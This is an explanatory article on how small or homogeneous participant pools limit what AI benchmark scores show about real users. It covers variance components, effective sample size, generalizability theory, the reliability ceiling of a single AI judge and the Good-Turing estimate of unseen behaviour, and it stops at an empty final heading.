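# Small participant pools in AI benchmarks: what a few people and tasks can show about real users

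## How people enter a benchmark and what its score is taken to show

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A task can be an exam question, a conversation, or a job such as repairing software. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks are the standard way to find out what a system can do, and researchers mostly report the results as if they were capabilities. For example, a system that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

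Benchmarks also depend on people. People write or choose the questions, and often they also grade the answers, take the test to provide a human score for comparison, or use an AI system while a researcher keeps the log. Here, a participant is anyone whose work or behaviour enters a benchmark in one of these ways, and the participant pool is all of them together. If the pool is small, or its members have little in common with the people who will eventually use the system, an accurate benchmark score can still be misleading about how the system performs elsewhere.

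### Four ways in

First Proof collects problems that research mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) names seventeen mathematicians behind the ten problems of the second round. For logistical reasons, the organisers looked for contributors mostly in the United States, and they asked for problems with a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors then tested their candidate problems on several leading models, which solved none of the ten in the final list. A score on this benchmark therefore measures performance on short-proof problems, largely from one country's mathematicians, that strong models had already failed to solve. Choosing tasks shapes a benchmark as much as writing them does. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI systems on 68 open problems from a public collection of questions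 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Bloom alone chose the 68 from 652.

Some people enter a benchmark as raters, who judge the work of others. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers from two organisations scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After filtering, 92 pairs of proposals remained. The "correct" answer for each is the preference of one rater who reported strong confidence, and other raters' scores agree with these answers 77% of the time. The correct answers therefore depend entirely on the judgment of these ten people, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the group's views may not represent those of other safety researchers. Thirty referees served as raters for the second batch of First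 Proof, grading solutions without knowing which system had produced them. However, the people who wrote the problems also suggested the referees, so one small group influenced both the questions and the grading.

Many papers also report a human score for comparison. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, that score is 85.27%. It comes from five people who each answered the same 300 questions and scored between 84.3% and 86.7%. Even a large study can have few people per task. *VISTA* (2026), which borrows human scores from several earlier benchmarks, describes the human study behind ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games that come without instructions. The study involved 486 members of the public, but only ten tried each game, and the human standard for the number of moves in a level is based only on players who finished it. For BabyVision, a test of visual perception,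 the human score comes from 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

Other people enter a benchmark by using an AI system. *ChatBench* (2025) recruited 650 paid participants through the online marketplace Prolific and collected their conversations with two models about questions in mathematics, physics and morality. *REAP* (2026) turns developers' everyday conversations with a coding assistant into test tasks, but only where the resulting code passed review and went into the shared codebase, so it excludes work the developers abandoned. Logs of this kind grow quickly without including many people. *AgentLogs* (2026) mentions a collection called TraceLab with 4,265 conversations from 43 developers, about a hundred each.

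### From the sample to everyone else

Most people read a benchmark result to learn about more than those 43 developers. The target population is the people and tasks that a claim covers beyond those in the sample, and a generalisation claim is a statement about that population that someone infers from the sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is unusually explicit about its target population. It proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Readers can check whether the people behind any human score match that description, and BabyVision's 16 graduates are plainly not such a sample.

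Readers usually have to infer the target population from the headline claim. In October, First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch and concluded that closed systems lead open-weight ones, whose internals anyone can download, by much more in research mathematics than across general benchmarks, where the research group Epoch AI had measured a lead of roughly four months. The evidence came from ten problems and one open-weight entrant, whose solutions all contained major errors. The best of the other systems answered nine problems correctly. A difference that large is very unlikely to come from luck in the choice of problems. The evidence about open-weight systems as a class is weaker, because a second open-weight entrant might have done noticeably better.

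Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treat this step as an open problem for the whole field. Some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting", write Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. In February 2026 NIST published a technical report, AI 800-3, that makes part of the problem precise. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate two quantities that a single percentage can stand for:

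- *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. If $p_i$ is the chance that the system answers question $i$ correctly, it is the average of $p_i$ over those $n$ questions.
- *Generalised accuracy* is performance on all the questions that might have been in the benchmark, meaning the average of $p$ over that wider universe.

Take a system that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time it runs. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% exactly, with no uncertainty at all. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain, because another 100 questions from the same universe would have produced a somewhat different score. If the 100 are a random draw, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Running the system again on the same questions does nothing to narrow it. NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the document, points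 out a practical consequence: two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and yet not in generalised accuracy. (The document also proposes statistical models that estimate the second quantity more precisely.)

NIST's distinction concerns questions, but it carries over to people. Suppose that a few participants each try every task in a benchmark with an AI system's help. Their average success rate can then support four different claims:

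| | These tasks only | Other tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| **These participants only** | How this pool did on this benchmark | How the same people would do on fresh tasks |
| **Other people like them** | How new recruits would do on the same tasks | How new recruits would do on fresh tasks |

The data directly establish only the result in the top left cell. Each step down or to the right adds uncertainty about which people or tasks happened to be in the sample, and most readers want to know the result in the bottom right cell.

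NIST defines generalised accuracy as accuracy on questions *similar to* those in the benchmark. By the same reasoning, a confidence interval that allows for the choice of participants applies only to people whom the same recruitment might have brought in. A company that recruits its own engineers as participants can calculate a sound interval for its engineers, but that interval doesn't show whether its customers resemble them.

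### Too few, too alike, or unlike the users

Critics often say a benchmark's sample is "too small" when they mean something else. People use the phrase for at least three different faults, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish.

A clinic wants to know how often its patients manage to book an appointment through a chatbot. Its patients are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80. The success rate falls steadily with age, from 90% among the youngest to 50% among the oldest, so the true average is 70%. The clinic knows none of this and runs a test in which each participant tries to make one booking.

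The clinic draws four patients at random from its list. Each patient is equally likely to be chosen, and the four can easily include a student and a pensioner. But four attempts are too few. The score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and more than a third of such draws would give 50% or less, while about a quarter would give 100%.

A sample has low variability when its data span little of the range found in the target population. Suppose the clinic tests 400 patients, all aged 50. Because this is a large group of typical patients, their score will be close to the true 70%, but it won't show that half of the clinic's oldest patients fail. The average from such a sample can still be accurate, as it is here, but the data cannot support any statement about the spread between people or about those at either end of the range.

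A large and varied group of participants can still be unlike the users. The clinic pays 400 members of an online panel, who range in age from 20 to 80 and work in every sort of job, and 88% of them succeed. But they use chatbots daily, and the typical panel member is more practised than the typical patient. Testing another 4,000 panel members would make the clinic more certain of the success rate without correcting for that difference.

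Any of the three can lead to underrepresentation, where a group or behaviour is missing from the sample or rarer in it than in the target population. To fix this, the first pool needs more people, the second needs a wider range of people, and the third needs people recruited from somewhere else.

Three published studies also draw their participants from particular groups. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares models with only 36 people, chosen for contrast: twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has 420 participants in its final data, all of them fact checkers from a pre-qualified pool with experience in testing AI models. Recruiting from such a pool is a sensible way to get careful answers, but the results are a poor guide to how the general public would do. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects almost 18,000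 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. It includes only developers who had switched on a particular logging tool, and the paper warns that these early adopters may differ from other users.

The five annotators in *PsycheMME* scored within 2.4 percentage points of one another. This could equally mean that almost anyone would get about 85% or that the five have similar backgrounds. Only scores from other people could show which explanation is right.

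### Six people and 84 tasks

In *Beyond Task Completion* (October 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues look for a repeatable way to measure how much effort a terminal user interface demands. Programs with such interfaces, including some file managers and database clients, display their menus as text in a terminal window and take commands from the keyboard. The researchers have an AI agent use the interface, record its keystrokes and the length of its written reasoning, and treat these as rough counterparts of a person's keystrokes and time. They use human participants to check whether the agent's effort follows human effort.

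Two of the authors wrote all the tasks. They tried 274 recent open-source programs, chose 15, and spent two months designing 84 tasks around the programs' main functions. One selection rule was that users must be able to discover a program's essential operations without outside instructions. This rule makes the test fair, but it probably also excludes some of the interfaces that people would find hardest. Software checks whether each task ended in the right state, so the benchmark has no raters.

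Six people then attempted all 84 tasks. Each had more than five years of programming experience and knew Linux and terminals well, and none had helped to choose the programs or write the tasks. Their results are the standard for comparison, and the software also recorded every key they pressed.

On their first attempts the six people completed 76.4% of the tasks, and the agent completed 82.9%. Despite these similar totals, people and the agent did not reliably fail the same tasks. The rank correlation between their completion rates (1 would mean the same order of difficulty, 0 no relation) was 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.57. Effort correlated more strongly, at 0.62 between human time and the agent's reasoning length and 0.77 between human and agent keystroke counts, with both intervals above zero. From this Hu and colleagues claim that the agent's effort can measure how much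 interaction a task demands. They apply this measure to 45 interfaces generated by coding agents and conclude that the interfaces mostly work but still need better usability.

To defend using six participants, they cite a rule from usability research about diminishing returns after the first few users. They also computed their intervals by randomly resampling programs, tasks, participants and agent runs 10,000 times, and they found the same pattern in effort with five configurations of the agent. Resampling is good practice and accounts for how much the six participants differ from one another, but every sample is drawn from the same six experts, so none can include a beginner. The five configurations vary the model and the form in which it receives the screen, but all are compared with the same 504 human attempts. The consistent pattern is evidence that the result does not depend on one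 version of the agent, but it provides no evidence about other people.

Hu and colleagues describe the six participants as an "initial homogeneous calibration rather than population-wide validation". The participants have similar backgrounds, but their completion rates ranged from 61.9% to 86.9% and their average time per task from 32 to 206 seconds. Two of the six scored 61.9%. Without those two, the human average would be 83.6%, slightly above the agent's instead of 6.5 points below it. The paper rightly puts little weight on the comparison between people and the agent.

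The authors also acknowledge that the agent is not a replica of human behaviour, that six experienced users cannot represent all user populations and that 84 tasks cannot cover every kind of terminal program. They do not address satisfaction, learning over time or accessibility for people with different abilities, and they do not use their results to rank models. They leave tests with more diverse users to future work.

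Six experts are too few even if the target users are all experienced developers. If the target users include people opening a terminal for the first time, the six are also unrepresentative, and recruiting sixty more experts would not fix that. The conclusion about generated interfaces has the weakest support, because none of the six tried those 45 programs. That conclusion rests on the agent's effort alone, and the evidence that the agent's effort tracks human effort comes from the six experts' work on the 15 original programs.

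## Why more tasks cannot make up for few participants

The six programmers in the terminal study made 504 attempts between them, but these are not 504 independent pieces of evidence about people. Someone who works well in a terminal does so on most of the 84 tasks, so after the first few tasks, each further attempt mostly adds detail about the same programmer.

### The variance of an average score

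Suppose that each of $P$ participants attempts each of $T$ tasks once. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The score of participant $p$ on task $t$ is then the sum of four parts:

$$Y_{pt} = \mu + a_p + b_t + e_{pt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean in the target population. The participant term $a_p$ is how far this person's average is above or below $\mu$, and the task term $b_t$ is how much easier or harder this task is than the average task. The residual $e_{pt}$ is everything else, such as a lucky guess, a lapse of attention or this person's knack for this task. One attempt per person and task is not enough to tell a knack from luck. Each of the three terms has a variance component, which measures how much that term varies across the target population. The components are $\sigma_P^2$ for participants, $\sigma_T^2$ for tasks and $\sigma_E^2$ for the residual.

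The headline score is the average of all $P \times T$ results. Averaging a number of independent draws divides their variance by that number. The headline score averages over $P$ participant terms, $T$ task terms and $PT$ residuals, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PT}$$

Adding tasks shrinks the second and third terms towards zero but does not change the first, the participant term, because the number of tasks does not appear in it. The formula assumes that the participants and tasks are random draws from the target population. It does not need bell-shaped distributions, so it also works for pass-or-fail results.

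### Eight people and 25 tasks

In a hypothetical benchmark, eight people attempt the same 25 tasks with an AI system's help. Each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the true average success rate is 60%. The participant variance is 0.04, so individual success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The task variance is 0.05 and the residual variance is 0.15.

Participants contribute 0.04/8 = 0.005 to the variance of the average, tasks contribute 0.05/25 = 0.002, and the residual contributes 0.15/200 = 0.00075. The total is 0.00775. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.088, or nearly nine percentage points.

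An analyst who treated the 200 results as independent would add up the three variance components, divide the total of 0.24 by 200, and take the square root to get a standard error of 0.035. That would be correct if 200 different people had each attempted a different task. But the actual variance of the mean is 0.00775, the same as about 31 independent observations would give, so the benchmark's effective sample size is about 31.

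The same variances give the following results for other designs:

| Design | Results collected | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people, 25 tasks | 200 | 0.088 | 31 |
| 8 people, 100 tasks | 800 | 0.075 | 42 |
| 8 people, unlimited tasks | unlimited | 0.071 | 48 |
| 16 people, 25 tasks | 400 | 0.070 | 49 |
| 40 people, 5 of the 25 tasks each | 200 | 0.061 | 64 |

With eight people, even an unlimited number of tasks would leave a standard error of 0.071. Adding eight more people on the original 25 tasks would reduce the error slightly further. The last design needs no more attempts than the first. If the organisers share out the tasks evenly, each task still gets eight attempts, so the task and residual terms stay the same, but the participant term falls from 0.005 to 0.001. With only 25 tasks, however, the standard error could not fall below 0.045, even with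 unlimited participants.

Extra tasks also make the mistaken calculation more misleading. In the first design, a supposed 95% interval based on the standard error of 0.035 would contain the true average only about 56% of the time. With 250 tasks per person, the same method would produce an interval about a third as wide, but the real error would hardly change, so the interval would contain the true average only about 23% of the time.

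*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds this pattern in real data, although the neglected variation comes from which AI model does the grading and how its instructions are worded, not from human participants. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included this variation. (In the invented example, the mistaken figure is 61% too small.) In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the usual 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the number of tasks grew, while Messing's corrected intervals still contained it 95% of the time.

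### Why the multiplier is 2.36

Researchers often multiply a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. That multiplier is correct when they know the standard error. Here they would have to estimate the spread between people from only eight people, who can easily happen to be more alike than people in general. If individual averages follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from eight of them will be less than half the true value about one time in six. An interval that uses 1.96 is then far too narrow.

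The *t* distribution allows for this. Its multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are one less than the number of people's averages. Eight people give seven degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.36, while six people would give a multiplier of 2.57. In the example, if the observed average were 60%, the interval would run from 39% to 81%. A multiplier of 1.96 would give 43% to 77%, and the analyst who assumed 200 independent results would report 53% to 67%.

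The multiplier of 2.36 is exact when all the uncertainty comes from differences between the eight people. It is slightly too large for the example, because some of the uncertainty there comes from the 25 tasks, whose variance is easier to estimate. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to combine the sources of uncertainty, gives about 12 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.18, so 1.96 is too small under either method.

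### Comparing two systems

Many benchmarks compare systems, and a small pool does this better if the same people try both systems on the same tasks. If someone's success rate with system A is 20 points above average because they are good at the tasks, it will also be 20 points above average with system B, so subtracting one score from the other removes that advantage. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that this holds for psychological experiments in general. How high or low each person scores overall adds nothing to the uncertainty about the difference between two conditions when everyone takes part in both.

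The system-by-participant interaction does not cancel. It is the extent to which the gap between the two systems differs from one participant to another. Suppose that system A gives terse answers that suit experts and confuse beginners, while system B explains every step. The average gap in a pool of eight then depends on how many beginners the organisers happened to recruit. Tasks have an interaction of the same kind, because one system may be better at spreadsheets and the other at letters. For two systems that all $P$ people try on all $T$ tasks, the variance of the difference is

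$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_{SP}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{PT}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{SP}^2$ is the variance of the system-by-participant interaction, $\sigma_{ST}^2$ is its counterpart for tasks and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of what is left. The 2 is there because each system brings its own set of these terms.

In the example, suppose 0.03 of the participant variance of 0.04 comes from people's general level and 0.01 from the interaction. With eight people and unlimited tasks, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.01/8 = 0.0025, so its standard error cannot fall below 0.05. With the multiplier of 2.36, the observed gap would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap were five points, the test would detect it only about one time in seven. Halving the minimum standard error to 0.025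 would take 32 people.

Giving each system its own group of eight would be worse, because the participants' general levels would no longer cancel. The limit would double to 0.10, even though the study would use twice as many people.

This depends on the size of the interaction, which is tiny in some fields. The tutorial *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* works through a psycholinguistic example in which differences between participants make up 29% of the variance and differences between items 6%. Variation in the effect under study from person to person makes up less than 0.1%. Because people in this example differ greatly in their overall level but hardly at all in the effect, more trials can largely substitute for more people. *How Many Participants?* recounts an analysis in which Baker and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data of 38 people. To detect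 a large effect of attention, they needed either about 20 people with 10 trials each or 8 people with 50 trials each. The second design used twelve fewer people but doubled the total number of trials from 200 to 400.

Benchmark designers should not assume the interaction is this small without measuring it. People bring different knowledge and habits to a chatbot, and they can give up, rephrase or check the answer, so I expect more variation than in reactions to a flash on a screen.

 

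### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this problem for half a century, though usually about whether more participants can make up for few tasks. In their now-standard vocabulary, researchers treat participants as a random effect when the people in a study stand for others who might have taken part, and as a fixed effect when the claim concerns only the people in the study. The same choice applies to tasks.

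In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark accused colleagues of a "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers studying memory or reading would show one list of words to a group of people and test whether the result would hold for other people. They then drew conclusions about words in general, although their statistics applied only to the words on the list. Clark proposed a test that accounts for variation between words as well as between people.

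The replies mostly accepted the problem but disputed Clark's remedy. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the true effect was zero. In extreme cases, an analysis that ignored variation between words or between people produced false positives at at least ten times the intended rate. But when words differed little, or the effect varied little from person to person, Clark's test was very conservative and so prone to miss real effects.

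Many researchers took the shortcut of analysing the data once by person and once by word, and accepting an effect that passed both tests. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, showed that this still yields too many false positives. They also argued that researchers had misunderstood Clark's point and that the right analysis depends on the design. For example, if every word appears in both conditions, its general difficulty cancels, just as a participant's general level cancels when the same person tries two AI systems, but words can still differ in the size of the effect. *A Further Look at the "Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (2003) examines one such case, in which only some of the words show the effect, and reports that there was still "quite a bit of confusion" about the analysis thirty years after Clark.

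Judd and colleagues applied the argument to sample sizes. They cite a survey of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets, their word for the faces, words or people to which participants respond. With so few targets, the chance of detecting a real effect levels off as participants are added, sometimes far below certainty, although many researchers assume that enough participants will eventually reveal any real effect. Benchmarks with many tasks and few people have the opposite imbalance, but the same limit applies because participants and targets play equivalent roles in the formula. When the two have similar variances, Judd and colleagues advise enlarging whichever sample is smaller, because adding ten to a sample of ten will generally help more than adding ten to a sample of 300.

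They also describe an alternative: recruiting people who resemble one another. This lowers the participant variance and narrows the interval without adding participants, but the result does not extend to people outside that narrow group, as with the six programmers in the terminal study.

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extended Clark's complaint from words to almost everything that psychologists sample. Yarkoni argues that researchers routinely treat people as a random effect but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalise over them. As a result, their written claims are broader than their statistics support. Benchmark studies can have the same problem with people, if they account carefully for the choice of tasks but not for the choice of participants.

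The article drew 38 published commentaries. In *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis* (2022), Yarkoni grouped them around how serious the problems are, whether generalisability is the best way to think about them, and what researchers should do. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, who reviewed the paper, had earlier objected to its basic argument, saying that it confuses induction with deduction. In his view, scientists derive a prediction from a theory and check whether it holds, rather than infer a general law from a sample of cases, so they do not need a random sample of all possible stimuli. Yarkoni replied in a blog post titled *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*.

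Lakens's distinction matters for some benchmark results. If a theory implies that no beginner can complete a certain task with a chatbot's help, one beginner who completes it refutes the theory, whatever the other seven participants do. But "users succeed 60% of the time" and "system A helps people more than system B" are claims about averages in a population. Anyone who puts a confidence interval around such an average is already generalizing from a sample, and for these claims Yarkoni's argument is stronger.

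### When participants can count as fixed

Leaving out the participant variance is sometimes correct. In the example, the four claims that the same average can support each have their own standard error:

| | These 25 tasks only | Other tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| **These eight people only** | at most 0.027 | 0.052 |
| **Other people like them** | 0.076 | 0.088 |

(The first figure is a maximum because the residual includes people's particular knacks for particular tasks, which would still be there if the same people repeated the same tasks.)

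A hospital with eight radiologists might want to know how well those eight will work with a new system. They are the whole target population, so the hospital can treat them as fixed and use 0.052. The system's manufacturer wants to sell it to other hospitals, so it needs to use 0.088 for the same data. It also needs the eight to resemble radiologists elsewhere.

Messing defends a similar choice for AI graders. Researchers usually pick a grading model on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of models, so Messing treats the grader as fixed in the statistical analysis. Messing's wider intervals, which allow for new graders, are too cautious when the claim concerns only a fixed panel. They then contain the true value 99–100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

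This defence rarely applies to human participants, because hardly anyone wants to know about the particular eight people who answered an advertisement. If another team could replicate the study with eight new people and still be checking the same claim, then participants are a random effect. They are still a random effect when there are too few of them to estimate their variance well, though that is a reason to report a wider interval or make a narrower claim.

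### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing developed the same algebra for exams. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, calling it generalizability theory, and Robert Brennan wrote a widely cited textbook on it in 2001. In this theory, the object of measurement is usually a student. The student's mark also depends on which essay questions came up and who marked the answers, and the theory assigns each of these sources of error its own variance component.

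*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes the two stages of generalizability theory. A generalizability study estimates the variance components from existing data. A decision study then puts other numbers of tasks and raters into the formula to find a design that would be reliable enough. The paper's data come from 30 students of Chinese who each wrote four pieces. Two human raters and seven AI models scored all 120 pieces. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

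The central quantity is a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between the objects of measurement. By convention, researchers often ask for at least 0.8.

### The single-judge ceiling

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, puts AI systems in the student's place. The raters' place goes to AI judges, meaning language models that grade other models' answers. With $T$ tasks, $J$ judges and one run of each judgment, the reliability of a comparison among systems is

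$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{SJ}^2}{J} + \dfrac{\sigma_R^2}{TJ}}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{SJ}^2$ is the system-by-judge interaction, the extent to which different judges favour different systems. The error terms are those of the earlier comparison formula, with judges instead of participants. With a single judge and unlimited tasks, reliability rises only as far as $\sigma_S^2/(\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{SJ}^2)$. Anand calls this limit the ceiling.

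To measure it, Anand collected about 350,000 judgments. The tasks came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, three well-known collections of open-ended requests. Forty-two systems answered them, each combining one of 14 models with one of three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, three times each. Anand also built a fourth set from only the tasks on which systems' scores differed widely, and tested it on a slightly different group of systems.

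| Task set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 tasks (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the claim covers. The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge that Anand reached through a different provider. Nobody would choose that panel in practice, so Anand takes the six current models as the main case. With those six, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets and falls just short on MT-Bench. The algebra guarantees a ceiling whenever judges favour different systems, but whether it is low enough to matter has to be measured.

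Even the six are less varied than their number suggests, since they come from only two companies. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. A second copy of the same judge added almost no independent information. Several participants recruited from one office may also be too similar to add much independent information.

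The scoring instructions also affect how many judges are needed. When Anand replaced a general-purpose rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. In these data, replacing judges with tasks takes many more tasks as the target reliability nears the ceiling. For a reliability of 0.75, one judge with 77 tasks does as well as two judges with 30. For 0.80, a single judge needs 860 tasks in one version of the analysis, where the ceiling is 0.804. In the matched version the ceiling is 0.798, so no number of tasks is enough.

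The limit nearly disappeared when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring one at a time. Anand had four judges compare each system's answers with those of a fixed reference model, showing each pair in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one judge was enough. Leaving out the oldest models, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, only lowered the ceiling to 0.954–0.974. The experiment was small, with 11 systems and 19 tasks in the final analysis, but the change is large enough to support Anand's conclusion that the low ceilings come from scoring answers one at a time, not from AI judging itself.

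When judges compared two answers, the order of the answers introduced a different error. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, so a study that always shows the new system first could find an improvement of typical size from the order alone. Adding judges with the same bias would not remove this error, but showing every pair in both orders largely does.

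Anand argues that the ceiling applies equally to human raters. In older data on machine-written summaries, human raters disagreed about systems more than AI judges did, relative to the real differences between the systems. It is less clear whether pairwise comparison would help human raters as much. It removes differences in how people use a scale, such as one rater's habit of never giving full marks. But an expert and a beginner may still prefer different answers because they need different things.

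## What a small or selected group never reveals

Researchers estimate a standard error from the differences among the people they tested, so it cannot reflect a habit that none of those people has, however common it is among users. If six people all type full sentences to a booking chatbot, their results may agree closely enough to give a narrow confidence interval and still not show what happens when someone sends a photograph of an appointment letter. Statisticians treat this as a separate property of a sample called coverage, which is the share of behaviour in the target population that belongs to kinds the sample includes.

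### The chance that everyone misses it

Suppose that a share $q$ of users behaves in a certain way and that a researcher draws $n$ participants at random. Each participant lacks the behaviour with probability $1-q$, so the whole sample lacks it with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

Six people miss a one-in-ten behaviour 53% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself six times is 0.53.

| Share of users with the behaviour | Chance that 6 people all miss it | Chance that 30 people all miss it | People needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
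|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 53% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 74% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 94% | 74% | 299 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on how common a behaviour could be when no participant shows it. The limit is the largest share of users, $q$, that would still produce this result one time in twenty. For six participants, solving $(1-q)^6 = 0.05$ gives $q = 0.39$, so the result is compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with 39% of users having the behaviour. For larger samples of $n$ people, the limit is roughly $3/n$, or about 5% with sixty people.

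Giving each person more tasks helps reveal some behaviours but not others. Anyone may occasionally mistype a date, and a person who makes 84 bookings will probably do so at least once. But someone who doesn't use a screen reader won't start using one because they are given more tasks. For lasting traits like this, $n$ is the number of people.

### Estimating the share that nobody has seen

The detection formula needs a value for $q$, which nobody has for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. An estimate of *all* the unseen behaviour together is still possible. Good published the method in 1953, reporting work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the purpose was code breaking, as *Besting Good--Turing* (2025) recounts. In the modern form, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets out in terms of animal species, the estimated chance that the next animal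 belongs to a new species is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of animals caught so far and $\Phi_1$ is the number of species caught exactly once.

The same count works for users. Suppose a chatbot gives twenty people a wrong answer, and a researcher records what each person does next. Nine rephrase the question, five give up and two ask for a source. The other four each do something different: one switches to Polish, one pastes in a screenshot, one telephones a friend and one asks the same question again in capital letters. Four of the twenty reactions occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next person will react in a new way is 4/20, or 20%. We can see why by treating each of the twenty in turn as the next person and comparing them with the other nineteen. Four of them reacted in a way that none of the others did.

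The estimate does not identify the missing reactions, and it covers only people the same recruitment would bring in. It also works poorly with very few participants. If six people all rephrase the question, the estimate is zero because no reaction occurred exactly once, yet up to 39% of users could still react differently. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types".

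When each person supplies many records, the researcher should count people instead of records. In a collection with a hundred conversations from each of 43 developers, one developer's habit might turn up fifty times and look common, even though no one else in the sample has it.

### Where the five-user rule comes from

Usability researchers, who watch people use software to find its faults, have a well-known rule that about five users are enough. It goes back to Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, who applied the detection formula to eleven studies. Five were tests with users and six were inspections by evaluators. If an interface has $N$ problems and one person reveals the average problem with probability $\lambda$, then $i$ people should reveal

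$$N\left(1-(1-\lambda)^i\right)$$

problems. The average $\lambda$ was 0.31, which means that five people would find 84% of the problems. But $\lambda$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 between studies, and at those extremes five people would find 47% or 99%.

*Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) gave the rule its popular form and rounded the figure to 85%. The article recommends running several small tests and fixing the interface after each one, so a budget for fifteen users covers three rounds of five. For a single test with no redesign, the cost-benefit calculation in the 1993 paper favoured seven users for a small project, fifteen for a medium-large one and twenty for a very large one. The recommendation to test five users therefore depended partly on budget and on the assumption that another test would follow.

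The formula also assumes that users are alike. Nielsen restricts it to "comparable users who will be using the site in fairly similar ways", and recommends testing three or four people from each group if a site serves two distinct groups, such as parents and children. *Why and when five test users aren’t enough* argues that even with this restriction, the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how individuals differ in the problems they reveal.

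Some problems are also much easier to find than others. A single average rate can still predict the total number of times users run into problems, but not the number of different problems they find. Nielsen and Landauer recognised the variation but argued that an average would still serve. Suppose that half of an interface's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find only 54% of the problems, because they would find nearly all the common ones and hardly any of the rare ones.

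One of the 1993 datasets shows signs of this. Fifteen people tested a set of office programs and revealed 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person each. By Good and Turing's reasoning, a sixteenth user would reveal about five new problems (76/15), while the fitted curve predicts about three.

### Tests of the rule

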